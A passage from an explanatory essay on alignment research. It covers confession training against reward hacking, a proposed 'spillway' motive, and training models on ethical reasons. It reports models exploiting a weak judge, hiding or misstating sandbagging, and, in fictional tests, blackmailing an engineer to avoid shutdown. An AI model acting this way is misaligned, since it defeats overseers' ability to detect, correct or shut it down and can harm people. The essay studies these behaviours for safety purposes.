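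The two rewards must be kept separate. If confessing triggered the ten-point penalty, an agent that had hidden a deletion would trade an expected loss of two points for a certain loss of ten, so it would need a bonus of more than eight points to confess. If confessing carries no penalty, even a small reward for honesty can be enough.

The judge of confessions is also a monitor, so a model might learn to fool it too. Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth will usually be easier. A model may find it almost impossible to solve a programming problem honestly but easy to show how it cheated. A judge that would otherwise miss the cheating can easily check a confession that points to it. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time.

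They tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to exploit this weakness, and the judge became worse at detecting failures in the main answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to almost 100%.

In later tests on other kinds of misconduct, training made models much more likely to admit what they had done. But in a test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, full confessions appeared to become less common, mostly because models admitted giving wrong answers without saying why. Models were less likely to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose.

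Confessions come after the harm, so they don't prevent it. They also cover only what the agent is asked about. Their main use may be to measure the gap between detected and actual harm, which the designer of a lasting penalty needs to know. But if the designer then penalized agents based on their confessions, they would again have a reason to lie.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving models an acceptable motive for cheating. Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach a model that it is allowed to want a high score on the current task. If the model then exploits a loophole, training should strengthen this fairly harmless desire rather than a more dangerous one. When the model is later put to use, developers would tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, which should remove the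 motive to cheat. A model with an acceptable motive would also have less reason to hide it. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and the researchers acknowledge that it might increase cheating by drawing attention to scores.

### Teaching the reasons

An agent that avoids harm for its own reasons has no need to hide harmful behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can give an agent such reasons. Their work at Anthropic followed the discovery that its Claude 4 models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

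Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation. The examples closely resembled the tests, but harmful behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then produced new examples in which the AI also explained its decision in terms of ethics and values. Training on these reduced harmful behavior to about 3%.

In another set of examples, less similar to the tests, a person faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. About three million tokens of these conversations brought the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of examples modeled on the tests. The quality of the reasoning seemed crucial. The rate of harmful behavior was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

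These results partly support Byrnes's doubts about honeypots. Training a model on situations like the tests improved its test scores but not its results in separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without greatly reducing it elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

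The advice conversations, by contrast, also improved the results of the broader audit. This suggests that training can teach a model more than how to avoid getting caught, at least if the model has already learned a great deal from human text. The experiments mostly trained the model to imitate good examples, so they don't compare explanations with penalties. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a model documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs that behave well, and the resulting improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. A designer could therefore teach the reasons first and add penalties afterward, when the agent is less inclined to look for ways around them.
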